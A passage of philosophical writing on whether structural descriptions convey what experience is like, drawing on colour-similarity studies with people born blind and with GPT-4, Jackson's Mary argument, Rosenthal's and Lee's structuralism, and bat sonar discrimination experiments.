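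If a quality is identified by its relations to all the others, two people who differ slightly over turquoise have no colours in common. Rosenthal avoids this result by identifying a quality only through its nearest neighbours, so a disagreement over turquoise doesn't affect red. A structuralist who prefers to use all the relations could say instead that qualities are nearly the same when their places in the structure are nearly the same, which seems more sensible than accepting the result.

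The unevenness of human colours can still help someone who has never seen any. Suppose a woman blind from birth has a complete map of them without the names, and a friend tells her that yellow is the hue that is most vivid when light and seems to become a different colour when dark. She could find the one place on the map that fits and use it to locate orange, red and the rest. If the map were perfectly symmetrical, she would need someone to tell her which place was which. With the uneven map, she can work out exactly where red belongs among the colours people see, though Paul might experience a different quality in that place.

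## Colour learned from words, by people born blind and by language models

People born blind hear colour words all their lives, and psychologists have tested how much of the structure of colour they learn this way. Nobody has given a person blind from birth a complete description of that structure, but learning from colour words comes close to Nagel's proposal to develop concepts that would explain sight to such a person. Ordinary talk about colour wasn't designed to do this, so if it conveys some of the structure, a description written for the purpose should convey more.

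### The colour circle

In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) tested three groups of sixteen students: those totally blind since early infancy, those who had gone blind later, at about fifteen on average, and those with normal sight. Each student received 36 cards, in print or braille, one for each pairing of nine colour names: red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet. The students ranked the cards from the most similar pair to the least. Marmor told them to treat two colours as similar if they blend into each other, and gave the example of white blending through grey into black.

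She then used multidimensional scaling to turn each group's rankings into a map. In all three groups, the names formed a ring in roughly the order of the rainbow. The early-blind group's ring differed from the others mainly in that gold and yellow had swapped places, as had purple and violet. The colours in each pair are neighbours and easy to confuse.

Memorising the rainbow does not seem to explain the early-blind students' ring. Ten of them reported that they had not used the rainbow or anything like it, and the ring was no better among the five who said they had. When Marmor asked how they had learned about colours, they mostly mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people.

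Individual students varied a lot in ways the group maps don't show. The ring accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44 per cent in the early-blind students'. One early-blind student's rankings fitted the group's ring at 83 per cent, close to the best figure among the sighted, while another's fitted at 8 per cent. The fit was above 50 per cent for all of the sighted students but only seven of the sixteen early-blind students. Some of this variation may have little to do with colour, since ranking 36 pairs of anything is fiddly and, in every group, the rankings of students with higher verbal intelligence scores fitted better.

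Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had already tried a similar test with six adults blind from birth, with a much less encouraging result. The colour names fell into two loose clusters, warm and cool, with almost no trace of a ring. They published the work in 1992 as *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, reporting that every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Marmor suspected that six people were too few to show how much blind people can know. That is plausible, because six people drawn at random from her own early-blind group would quite often include four or more of the nine who fitted poorly.

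Later studies mostly agree with Marmor. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) cites similarity ratings by blind people that yield the usual colour wheel. Armin Saysani and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, and the two groups gave similar answers.

So at least some people who have never seen a colour have learned how the main hues are arranged. But their knowledge is coarse, because nine names cover very little of the vast range of shades that sighted people can tell apart, most of which have no name.

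In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), Saysani asked blind and sighted people to match tones of different pitch to named colours. The blind people chose much as the sighted people did, except that they did not distinguish red from green. One might expect this gap, since Palmer thought these two hues might be exchanged without anyone noticing. One suggestion for detecting such an exchange was to compare colours with sounds, but the blind participants did not make that distinction between red and green.

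The sighted participants' choices may have depended on how red looks, or on having seen which loud things are red. A blind person hears a fire engine's siren without seeing that the engine is red. Blind people do have some associations of this kind. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

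### Which things have which colours

Knowing how colours are related is different from knowing which things have which colours. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave twenty people born blind and twenty sighted people cards with the names of thirty animals, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Another thirty-five sighted people did some of the tasks online. The blind and sighted groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

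The difference is starker for individuals. On average, a sighted person's colour sorting correlated at 0.53 with that of the other sighted people, while a blind person's correlated at only 0.12 with the sighted people's. Sighted people grouped pigs with flamingos, and polar bears with sheep and swans. Blind people did not form these groups. They also hardly agreed with one another (0.18), so they were not relying on a shared but mistaken scheme.

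Locke would have predicted a different result, because he thought a blind person could at least memorise facts such as that marigolds are yellow. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted participants found the easiest dimension to put into words. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Their blind participants thought, for example, that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such inferences work well for fur and wings but help little with colour, since nothing about being a flamingo or a pig suggests pink.

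In 2021, Kim, Bedny and other colleagues followed this up by asking twenty blind and nineteen sighted people how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons probably would, that two cars might well not, and that two stop signs would because their colour matters to their use. Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that blind people made similar inferences about objects completely new to them. Someone can evidently be confident that two bananas match while being unsure what colour they are, since in this line of research only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, whereas all of the sighted ones did.

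The results from Bedny, the senior researcher, show that blind people understand why things have the colours they do, which is more than Locke allowed. They therefore have one kind of depth, contrary to the intuition she describes that a blind person could learn facts about colour but "would still miss out on in-depth understanding of color" (National Eye Institute, 2021). But this understanding would be just as good if all the colour names were shuffled, because a person can know that two lemons match without knowing anything about yellow in particular. It therefore does not answer Locke's complaint about scarlet.

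In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked nineteen people born blind and fifty-nine sighted people how many colours artefacts would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. On average, blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's estimates. Both groups gave higher estimates for objects whose makers would want them to be colourful. When asked about the fairy tale book, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, while a blind participant reasoned that "colors grab a kid's attention".

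### A learner with only text

People born blind can attach colour words to what they feel and hear, such as red to heat and green to the hardness of unripe fruit, so it is difficult to say how much of their knowledge of colour comes from words alone. A *language model*, a program trained to predict text, is a more extreme case, since a model trained only on text has no senses.

Early evidence came from the group that developed the method of matching colours without labels. In 2023 they asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the difference between every pair of the 93 colours that people had rated. The models received each colour as a hex code, six characters that specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Pure red is FF0000 and a common orange is FFA500. Unlike colour names, these codes contain physical information, so a model could in principle calculate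 similarities from them. As a check, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment* also reports differences calculated directly from the amounts of the three lights, and others calculated with a standard formula for how different two colours look. The table compares each set of results with the ratings of people with typical colour vision.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with human ratings | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
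| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| Standard colour-difference formula | 0.71 | 4 |
| Amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5 |
| Chance | – | 1 |

GPT-4 did far better than either calculation, so it was probably not just doing arithmetic on the codes. When its ratings were compared with those of colour-blind people, only one colour matched correctly, so it had learned the structure of colour as most people see it.

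The 85 matches can't fairly be compared with the lower rate of 51 per cent between two groups of typical humans. Those groups were much smaller than the full human sample compared with the model, so their averages were noisier.

It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 learned this from words alone. OpenAI has not published the details of its training, and *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment* allows that images may have contributed. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used, released a few months later, as trained only on text. If images did help, GPT-3.5 is better evidence about words, and it learned something but much less. Newer models are far more capable, but many also learn from pictures, which makes them worse tests of what words alone can convey.

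Other studies suggest that language does carry much of this structure. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024) found that GPT-4 sorted the same hex codes into different categories when asked in Russian and in English, so the codes alone did not determine its answers. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how closely colours are associated with various concepts correlate strongly with people's, though it treats GPT-4 as a model of both language and vision.

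When Hauptman and colleagues gave GPT-4 their task about colourful objects, its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Within the matched pairs, its answers about how much more colourful one object was than the other correlated with the blind participants' answers (0.6), but not reliably with the sighted participants' (0.23). To explain its answer about instruction manuals, it wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". As a text-only model, it had seen no manuals, so it must have learned how sighted people justify such answers along with the answers themselves.

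Models can also produce more colour facts than blind people do. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. They add that some smaller models answer "green" for bananas, because people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. People rarely write that a banana is yellow. This tendency may also help explain why only half of the blind participants in the earlier research called bananas yellow, though blind people seem less easily misled than models by how often a word occurs.

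Beyond colour, the evidence is more mixed. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a discussion of work by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that language models can help separate what language contributes to our concepts from what the senses contribute. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that models may struggle to judge how strongly a single word is associated with the senses and with movement. Wu and colleagues found that extra training on some human ratings substantially improves these judgments.

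Blind people seem to be good at this kind of task. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, had seventeen early-blind and seventeen sighted Dutch speakers rate a hundred nouns from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience each thing through each sense. For sight, the blind group averaged 4.09 and the sighted group 4.36, but the difference was not significant. The researchers asked about "people" because they assumed that blind participants would answer 0 to every question about sight if asked about their own experience.

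Given that wording, a blind participant who rates "goldfish" highly for sight is correctly describing other people's experience. So the results support Nagel's hope that someone who cannot have an experience could still understand a description of it. People who have never seen colour can acquire structural knowledge of it, even through ordinary conversation. It is harder to test with cards and ratings whether they still lack any *knowledge*, rather than just the experience.

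### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson designed the story of Mary to answer this question. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Mary sits in a room and learns from a black-and-white television every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and use the word "red". Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts about experience are not physical.

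The blind people in these experiments know much less about colour than Mary does, and some are unsure what colour bananas are. We therefore cannot infer from their ignorance of how red looks what someone with complete knowledge would be missing. But the studies do rule out the view that what Mary gains by leaving her room is knowledge of similarities between colours, such as that red is closer to orange than to green, because people born blind can learn these from how others talk about coloured things such as rubies.

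On Jackson's original view, Mary learns a new fact. This is the simplest explanation of why she would be surprised, and it fits how people talk, since we say that she finds out what red is like. Jackson concluded that physicalism is false, but her surprise does not require that conclusion. Many physicalists think she learns an old fact in a new way, much as someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* might be surprised to hear that Samuel Clemens did. Jackson later gave up the argument and became a physicalist.

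In a 1980 review of the book in which Nagel had reprinted his bat essay, Laurence Nemirow proposed that knowing what an experience is like is an *ability* to imagine it. Lewis's best argument for his own version of this view is that Mary's difficulty is not specific to physics. If there were non-physical facts about colour and someone wrote them all down in a textbook, Mary could read that in her room too, and it would not help her. Lewis thought that if lessons of any kind are useless, what she lacks is probably not information.

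The argument is good, but someone who believes in the new fact can reply that a person has to have the experience to understand that page of the textbook. Locke would have said the same about the word "scarlet".

Very fine shades are also a problem for the ability view. A man looking at one particular red knows what it is like while he is looking. An hour later he cannot imagine that exact shade or pick it out from its neighbours. So he seems to know what the shade is like without having the abilities that are supposed to make up that knowledge. Lewis could say that the man has them while he is looking, but it is odd to credit him with an ability to imagine the shade if he loses that ability as soon as he looks away. The ability view explains well what blind people and Mary cannot do, but it is less convincing as an account of everything there is to know about what a colour is like.

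Daniel Dennett thought that Mary might learn nothing. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. Mary points out that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She already knew exactly how blue things would affect her nervous system and what thoughts they would cause in her, so she could tell the colour from her own reactions. Dennett claimed that the usual story does not prove she learns something, because we fail to imagine knowing *everything* physical and just imagine somebody who knows a lot. He did not claim that his version proves she learns nothing.

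Dennett is right that our intuitions about Mary are probably about a merely well-informed person. But his version shows only that she can recognise blue when she sees it. Churchland's readers could recognise stygian blue from a description, and most of them still could not imagine it beforehand. To show that Mary learns nothing, Dennett would also have to show that she could imagine blue in her black-and-white room, and the banana example does not show this.

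Real people who gain sight do not do as well as Dennett's Mary, even with shapes. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who could see after treatment for near or total blindness. They could tell objects apart by sight but could not connect them with the objects they already knew by touch. A cube has the same structure whether one sees it or feels it, so somebody in their position seems unlikely to recognise red at first sight from a description. Dennett could fairly answer that the children did not have Mary's scientific knowledge.

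A good map could still help such a person later. She would need to see more than one red rose, but once she had seen enough colours to notice which ones looked alike, she could match them to the map by the distances between them, as the computer did with Ines's colours and Paul's. She would then know which colour was red without anyone telling her.

### Having the map without the colours

A structuralist can accept all the experimental findings and deny that they count against structuralism. On Rosenthal's account, the stimuli a perceiver can tell apart determine each quality's place in a quality space. When a woman born blind says that red is more like orange than like green, the only stimuli she has told apart are words. She cannot tell a red patch from a green one. She has learned a true description of a quality space, but none of her own perceptions has a place in it, so a structuralist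 would not expect her to be able to imagine red.

The best evidence for this distinction comes from Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants. Their rankings yielded the ordinary colour circle when they worked from colour names, but the circle collapsed along its red-green dimension when they ranked the colours themselves. Each of them therefore had one structure learned largely from other people and another that reflected what they could see. Even a participant with no working cones, who presumably saw only light and dark, came close to the ordinary circle when working from names.

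Brain scans provide similar evidence. Ostarek and Bottini describe an experiment in which people judged the similarity of colour words. In sighted people, activity in an area of visual cortex that processes colour reflected how similar the colours were. In blind people, activity in areas associated with language did so instead. A second experiment, on the colours of fruit and vegetables, found such a pattern in part of the temporal lobe in both groups, but in the visual colour area only in sighted people. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people born blind "red" produced responses in the same areas as "justice", but that the answer was still far from definitive. These results are what one would expect if blind people have only the description, though they cannot establish that imagining red depends on activity in the visual area.

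*Language writ large* makes a similar point about language models, which it says completely lack the capacity that connects our words to the things they refer to. GPT-4 receives different codes for different colours, but it can tell them apart only as strings of characters. FF0000 and FE0000 are different strings, even though hardly anyone could see the difference between the two reds. A space built from what the model can tell apart would therefore look nothing like human colour space, although the model's similarity ratings match human ratings very well.

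Marmor's result gives Rosenthal a better argument against relying on similarity judgments than his complaint about introspection. Marmor used the standard technique correctly and got a colour circle from people who had no colour perceptions. A researcher who had only the rankings could not have known that these people lacked them. Similarity judgments can reveal the structure of someone's colour qualities only if we already have reason to think she is judging colours she sees.

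The reply defends structuralism as a theory of what qualities are, but it is less helpful to anyone who hoped that a structural description would enable a blind person to imagine red. A full structuralist may say that the blind person lacks only an ability. Neither the rankings nor the brain scans can show that the description was complete, so this claim has to rely on Nemirow and Lewis's account, which has difficulty with fine shades.

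## Bat sonar described by what the bat can tell apart

People born blind can learn the structure of colour from how sighted people talk about colours. Bats cannot describe sonar to us, but researchers can train a bat to respond differently to two echoes. The smallest difference it responds to is a just-noticeable difference (JND). Rosenthal sees this kind of testing as an advantage of building quality spaces from JNDs, since a bat cannot report whether one echo is more like a second than like a third. If he is right, his method should work on Nagel's own example.

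### How sonar works

Bat calls are short and very high-pitched. *Adaptive Echolocation and Flight Behaviors in Bats Can Inspire Technology Innovations* gives a typical range of 25 to 150 kHz, and some calls last half a millisecond. People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz. A bat searching for insects may call around ten times a second, and more than a hundred times a second as it closes in on one.

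The bat gets distance from the delay between a call and its echo. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second and has to go out and come back, so

distance = 340 × delay / 2

with the delay in seconds. An object one metre away returns an echo after about 5.9 milliseconds. Echoes from farther away are also fainter, but a small moth nearby and a large one farther off can sound equally loud. For this reason Baier and Wiegrebe (2018), in *Flutter sensitivity in FM bats. Part I*, call delay an absolute cue to distance and loudness only a relative one.

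Direction is harder to tell, because every sound that enters an ear shakes the same eardrum, whereas light from different directions falls on different cells of the retina. A bat has to compare the sound at its two ears to tell whether an echo comes from the left or right. *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* lists differences in loudness, arrival time and the mix of frequencies, though a bat's head is so small that arrival time may not help much. To judge height, the bat can use the tragus, a flap of skin in the outer ear that alters an echo's frequencies depending on how high the echo comes from.

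Texture also changes the frequencies. A rough surface reflects sound from two depths at once, and the deeper reflection has farther to travel. If the surface has depth d, the extra journey is 2d. When that is half a wavelength, the two reflections cancel, which happens at the frequency

f = 340 / 4d

A surface with relief 0.9 mm deep removes sound at about 94 kHz from the echo, well within the range of many bats' calls. Relief 0.1 mm deep would remove sound only at 850 kHz. No bat call goes that high, so the echo should be like one from a smooth surface.

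Movement changes the pitch of an echo, an effect called the Doppler shift. If something approaches the bat at v metres per second, the frequency of its echo rises by a fraction of about 2v/340. An insect's wing moving towards the bat at two metres per second would raise an 80 kHz call by a little under 1 kHz. Horseshoe bats use long calls at a constant frequency, which are well suited to measuring these shifts. According to Baier and Wiegrebe, more than 80 per cent of echolocating species instead use short calls that sweep through many frequencies. These are better for judging distance but may be worse for detecting movement.

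### What trained bats can tell apart

In Baier and Wiegrebe's own experiment, for example, a bat sat at the fork of a small Y-shaped maze, with a microphone and a loudspeaker behind each arm. The equipment picked up the bat's calls, delayed them and played them back, so the bat heard echoes as if from two objects. One seemed to stay still, 72 cm away, and the other seemed to move back and forth. The bat got food if it crawled towards the still one. The experimenters then reduced the movement until the bat chose correctly on only 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

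When the object moved back and forth twice a second, or several hundred times a second, the six bats noticed changes in delay of less than 100 microseconds either way, which corresponds to less than 2 cm. At 20 or 50 movements a second, the changes had to be about 400 to 700 microseconds, or roughly 7 to 12 cm, for the bats to notice them.

Other experiments have tested whether bats can tell which of two still objects is closer. Finneran, Jones and colleagues (2018) report in a summary of these results, in *Jittered echo-delay resolution in bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*, that six species could detect differences of 1 to 2 cm, while the greater horseshoe bat needed 3 to 4 cm. The smallest difference bats can detect may grow with distance. In *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar?*, three bats judging objects about two metres away needed differences of 3.2, 3.9 and 5.4 cm.

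These figures probably understate what bats can do, because a bat turns its head from one object to the other, which changes the delays. James Simmons avoided this problem by alternating the echo on one side between two delays from call to call and keeping the delay on the other side fixed. The bat had to choose the side where the delay changed. Big brown bats could do this when the two delays differed by well under a microsecond, and in 1990 Simmons and his colleagues reported success at a difference of about 10 nanoseconds, equivalent to moving an object less than two thousandths of a millimetre.

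Beedholm and Møhl argued in *Bat sonar* (1998) that badly matched electrical components could have slightly distorted the delayed echoes, so that the bats were hearing the distortion rather than the delay. Simmons, Ferragamo and Sanderson tested this in *Echo delay versus spectral cues for temporal hyperacuity* (2003). They varied how much of the delay came from the suspect components and found that the bats' performance depended on the total delay, not on how much of it those components contributed. They also measured the signals and found no distortion.

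This makes the original result more credible, but the reply came from the laboratory that had reported it. Other groups confirmed that bats notice jumps of less than a microsecond, but they tested only down to hundreds of nanoseconds. Finneran and colleagues still called the 10-nanosecond result controversial in 2018. Even Simmons and colleagues put bats' ordinary acuity at only about one microsecond.

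How precisely a bat can tell directions apart by sonar depends heavily on the task. It can place a single object to within about 1.5 degrees horizontally, but it is much worse at separating objects that return echoes at the same time. In *The Spatial Resolution of Bat Biosonar Quantified with a Visual-Resolution Paradigm*, Geberl, Kugler and Wiegrebe (2019) tested this by having bats report a target straight ahead while other echoes arrived from the left and right. The bats succeeded only when those echoes came from far to the side, and the limit was about 80 degrees, compared with 0.02 degrees for human sight. In LMU's *Making the best of sparse information* (2019), Wiegrebe says that a bat would find it extremely difficult to tell by sonar how many fingers someone is holding up. He and his colleagues think bats compensate by calling repeatedly as they fly.

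Simon, Knörnschild and colleagues (2014), in *Biosonar resolving power*, tested texture with nectar-feeding bats in free flight. They covered celluloid balls with tiny glass beads and put one ball above each of two feeders. Only the feeder with the finer beads gave sugar water. The bats could tell a coating from a nearly smooth one once its beads were larger than about 0.38 mm. Four bats then chose between pairs of coatings:

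| Bead sizes (mm) | Difference (mm) | Correct choices (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.063 and 0.260 | 0.197 | 55 |
| 0.350 and 0.411 | 0.061 | 69 |
| 0.350 and 0.517 | 0.167 | 76 |
| 0.702 and 0.917 | 0.215 | 60 |

The bats did better with a difference of 0.061 mm near the threshold than with one three times as large below it. Simon and colleagues think this is because the 0.411 mm beads cancel a little of the call's highest frequencies and the 0.350 mm beads cancel none, so the first ball sounds rough and the second smooth. The bats also did better on this pair than on the coarsest, but the gap was too small to rule out chance with so few animals. They did clearly better on the 0.350 and 0.517 mm pair than on either the finest or the coarsest pair.

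Baier, Wiegrebe and Goerlitz (2019), in *Echo-Imaging Exploits an Environmental High-Pass Filter to Access Spatial Information*, found something similar with rippled discs that imitated water. With about 71 ripples per metre, bats could tell a rippled disc from a flat one when the ripples were only 1.5 mm high. With 18 per metre, the ripples had to be about 8 mm high. With four per metre, none of the six bats noticed ripples 32 mm high. Bats probably can't use sonar to tell a pond with a long swell from a still one.

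### The shape of the space

A quality space for sonar would therefore need to represent differences in distance, horizontal position, height, loudness, texture and movement. The experiments do not show that it has six dimensions, one for each of these. Height and texture both alter the mix of frequencies, so a bat might sometimes mistake a change in one for a change in the other. As with the grey and reddish patches, finding the number of dimensions requires comparing stimuli that differ in two ways at once, and most of these experiments deliberately changed one thing at a time.

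The bat makes much finer distinctions in some regions of the space than in others. It can barely tell apart coatings below about 0.38 mm, but it can detect small differences just above that. Its finest distinctions are in distance, though how fine they are depends on which estimate is right in the dispute over delay. Between half a metre and two metres, there are 100 steps if each is 1.5 cm, as in the experiments with two still objects. There are about 8,800 if each step is one microsecond of delay, and nearly 900,000 if each is 10 nanoseconds.

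This matters a great deal to Rosenthal, because he measures how alike two qualities are by the number of JNDs between them. Which of these numbers is right could determine whether near and far objects differ much more than smooth and rough ones. He wants the finest discriminations a perceiver can make, which favours the smallest well-supported step. But a bat that notices an echo jumping might be unable to tell apart two steady distances that differ by the same amount. His definition of a JND does not settle which task should count.

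Clark would object that most of this map does not describe qualities. He argues that the same tone could come from a different place without changing in quality, so place is not one of its qualities. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that place is different from pitch, timbre and loudness. He counts heard location as a further mental quality because hearers can tell apart the places sounds come from. The dispute makes little difference to Nagel's question. If Clark is right, a description of the bat's sonar needs a quality space and an account of how the bat locates things, but both would still describe structure.

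Much of the map has not been measured. The thresholds come from different species doing different tasks, but Rosenthal's method requires a separate map for each individual. Individuals can differ greatly. In *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations*, five pipistrelles had to tell apart two objects with the same shape but different textures. Two were right 93 and 80 per cent of the time, but the average for all five was 68. Baier and colleagues compared each rippled disc with a flat one, and no one has yet tested whether bats can tell the ripple patterns from one another.

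### What someone who learned the space would know

Suppose researchers fill in the map of what one bat can tell apart, and a woman learns it. She can say which surfaces the bat will confuse. She knows that it will have trouble separating two moths side by side, but will easily notice if one moves a few centimetres closer to the bat. This is structural knowledge, and she could have it even if she were deaf. Nagel might reply that she knows what the bat can do, but not what sonar is like for the bat.

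Lee argues that such knowledge can be about what the experience is like. He defines a *structural fact* about experience as one that ascribes to it only the property of being an experience and some purely structural property, such as having a certain number of dimensions. "The bat's sonar experiences vary in six ways" would be an example, if it is true. "Sonar is more like hearing than like sight" would not be a structural fact, because it mentions particular kinds of experience.

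To understand a structural fact about experience, then, one needs the concept of experience and some structural concepts. Lee argues that both are available from every point of view. Anything with a point of view has some experience, and the concept of experience is so general that any experience is enough to form it. Structural concepts such as number, part and distance are used in mathematics and physics, which Nagel himself treats as models of objectivity. So anyone can in principle understand structural facts about experience, whatever senses they have.

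Lee argues that even if we get structural concepts from our own experience, we are not limited to the structures it happens to have. People understand a space with a trillion dimensions, though probably nobody's experience has that many. Ordinary mathematics also seems able to describe the structure of experience. We can sensibly ask whether time and our experience of time are both continuous, which would make no sense if "continuous" meant something different in each case.

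Lee's claim covers even a creature that has only ever felt one dull ache. It is hard to believe that such a creature could learn geometry, though Lee would attribute this to its intellect rather than its point of view. The bat case avoids this difficulty because humans already have geometric concepts.

Critics can grant all this and still deny that structural facts are about what an experience is like, since a shop's colour scanner could have the same structure. Lee replies that most of what we know about the physical world is also structural, and nobody concludes that physics contains no physical facts. Structural facts about experience also resemble other facts about what it is like. We can discover them by introspection, as when someone notices that orange looks closer to red than to green, and a complete account of an experience would include them. This seems right, because someone who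 learned that her colour experience had a fourth dimension would have learned something about how colours look to her.

Lee answers the objection that a description of structure is incomplete by saying that a list of qualities would be incomplete too. If we know that someone's experience contains red and green, we still need to know how they are arranged. He is right about arrangement, but a description of structure is less complete than a list of qualities. Lee himself thinks it plausible that the likenesses between colours depend on their qualities. If so, someone who knew all the qualities could work out which colours were alike, but knowing only the likenesses would not be enough to work out the qualities.

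He argues more convincingly that structural facts are worth knowing. He imagines aliens with two unfamiliar kinds of experience. One has exactly the structure of human colour experience, and the other has seven dimensions, perfect symmetry and no boundary. Knowing this would not tell us fully what either was like, but it would rule out many possibilities. Structural facts can also be very specific without becoming harder for an outsider to understand. By contrast, more people can understand "it is a visual experience" than the more specific "it is scarlet".

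Understanding a claim about the structure of an experience is different from finding out whether it is true. Lee argues that there is an explanatory gap for structure, meaning that the physical facts about a creature do not imply what structure its experience has. Suppose we know every physical fact about a creature and also know that it is conscious. Its experience might have one dimension and no parts, or ten dimensions and many parts. Lee thinks the physical facts may make one of these hypotheses more plausible but cannot rule out the other.

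Sonar experiments record a bat's choices, which may not show what it experiences. Raffman's human subjects matched colours more finely than they reported seeing them, and a bat might likewise pick out a jumping echo without experiencing the jump. Researchers therefore need a principle for inferring what a bat's experience is like from what it can tell apart. Lee suspects that this may make the structure of experience about as hard to discover as its qualities. The woman with the finished map understands a description of the bat's experience, but whether the description is true depends on that principle and on whether the bat has any experience.

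### Nowhere to start comparing

Rosenthal accepts Lee's argument but thinks a description of structure can convey more. Lee thinks someone who knew the whole structure of a foreign sense would still not know its qualities. Rosenthal identifies each quality by its place in that structure, so for him a complete description of the structure describes every quality the bat has. He also thinks comparison makes a quality easy to describe to someone who has never experienced it.

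That last claim fits badly with the way Rosenthal separates the senses. He uses JNDs, whereas philosophers have often thought that we can distinguish sight from hearing only by how they feel. Two reds can be barely distinguishable, but a red light and a musical note never are, so no JND connects a colour with a sound. Each sense therefore has its own space.

He does not combine this with his claim that only the number of JNDs measures likeness, but together the two claims seem to imply that a colour and a sound have no degree of likeness, not even a low one, because the distance between them can't be counted in JNDs. If sonar is a wholly foreign sense, its space has no point in common with any human space, so there is no point from which to start comparing them.

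Just-noticeable differences (JNDs) always belong to one perceiver, so no chain of them could run from a human to a bat. The larger problem is that the human has no quality of her own in a space of the right kind. Hume's man had blues on both sides of the missing one. Mary had greys, and a series of increasingly vivid patches could have connected them with red. No such series connects anything we see, touch or taste with the experience of a sense we lack.

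A defender might start from properties that several senses detect. People can feel the roughness of Simon's balls, and they can see how far away a wall is. Rosenthal's rule even looks doubtful for such properties. Someone who looks at one rod while feeling another behind a screen can presumably identify the smallest difference in length that she notices. If this counts as a JND between sight and touch, the spaces for those two senses are connected, and the bat's sonar space might be connected to ours in the same way.

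Rosenthal cannot easily accept this help. He holds that each sense has its own qualities of size, shape and location, and that infants have to learn which visible sizes go with which felt ones. On this view, the woman with the rods relies on a match she learned long ago, not on a likeness between the two qualities. The children who gained sight late fit his view well, since they could not at first connect the objects they saw with objects they knew by touch. Most people have never learned to match sonar with anything, though some blind people who use echoes may have.

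One can also compare whole spaces of experience, as Lee does when he says that an alien's experiences might have the same structure as our colours. The two spaces don't need to share a point. But the comparison conveys only structural knowledge, and the same structure could fit qualities of any kind, just as Atkins's description fits both scarlet and the sound of a trumpet.

Rosenthal's best answer is to go back to his definition, by which one of the bat's qualities is whatever enables it to tell a coating of 0.411 mm beads from coatings that are barely different. A human can understand that, and if a quality's role in perception settles which quality it is, she then knows which one is meant. But she identifies it by reference to the beads, when she was supposed to identify it by comparison with familiar qualities. She knows which quality it is in the way that someone who has never eaten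 Vegemite knows which taste "the taste of Vegemite" refers to.

So the objection doesn't affect Rosenthal's theory of what qualities are, but it counts heavily against his claim that they are easy to describe to a stranger. It also makes Lee's position harder to defend than he suggests. Lee expects that only "inconceivably exotic" creatures would leave us with nothing but pure structure, but if Rosenthal separates the senses correctly, one foreign sense in an otherwise familiar mammal would be enough. Sonar may not be such a sense, because an echo is itself a sound, and a bat may well be able to confuse it with some other sound.

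## Whether the bat has a point of view at all

If there is nothing it is like to be a bat, a description of its sonar cannot leave out what sonar is like for the bat. The philosopher Kathleen Akins raised this possibility in *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993). Nagel had proposed describing experience without relying on imagination. Akins tried to do this for bats, using physiologists' findings about the bat brain, and came to doubt that bats have a point of view.

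Akins uses "point of view" more narrowly than Nagel does. For Nagel, creatures share a point of view if they are similar enough to understand one another's experiences. Akins thinks a bat has a point of view only if it represents the world as containing particular objects, such as this moth or that tree.

### The control panel

Akins argued against the idea that bats see with sound. Salzani (2022), in *Looking at Bats*, traces this idea to Griffin and to Richard Dawkins, who argued in 1986 that bats and people need the same kind of internal model of where things are. Dawkins thought it made no difference that bats build the model from echoes and people build it from light.

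Akins thought sound was poor material for such a model. Most natural light comes from one reliable source, the sun, but a bat has to make its own sound, wait for the echo and pick it out from other noises. Sound also fades quickly. She put the range of most bats' sonar at about three metres, which is why her title calls the bat myopic.

The bat is "boring" because it hunts by repeating one routine. It searches for an insect, approaches it and catches it, changing its calls at each stage, and then starts again. Different regions of its auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, each extract a particular kind of information. Akins pictures these regions as gauges on a control panel that show the target's distance and direction, the bat's flying speed and whether the target is suitable to eat. An operator, whom she calls the "wingflapper", watches the gauges and works the wings.

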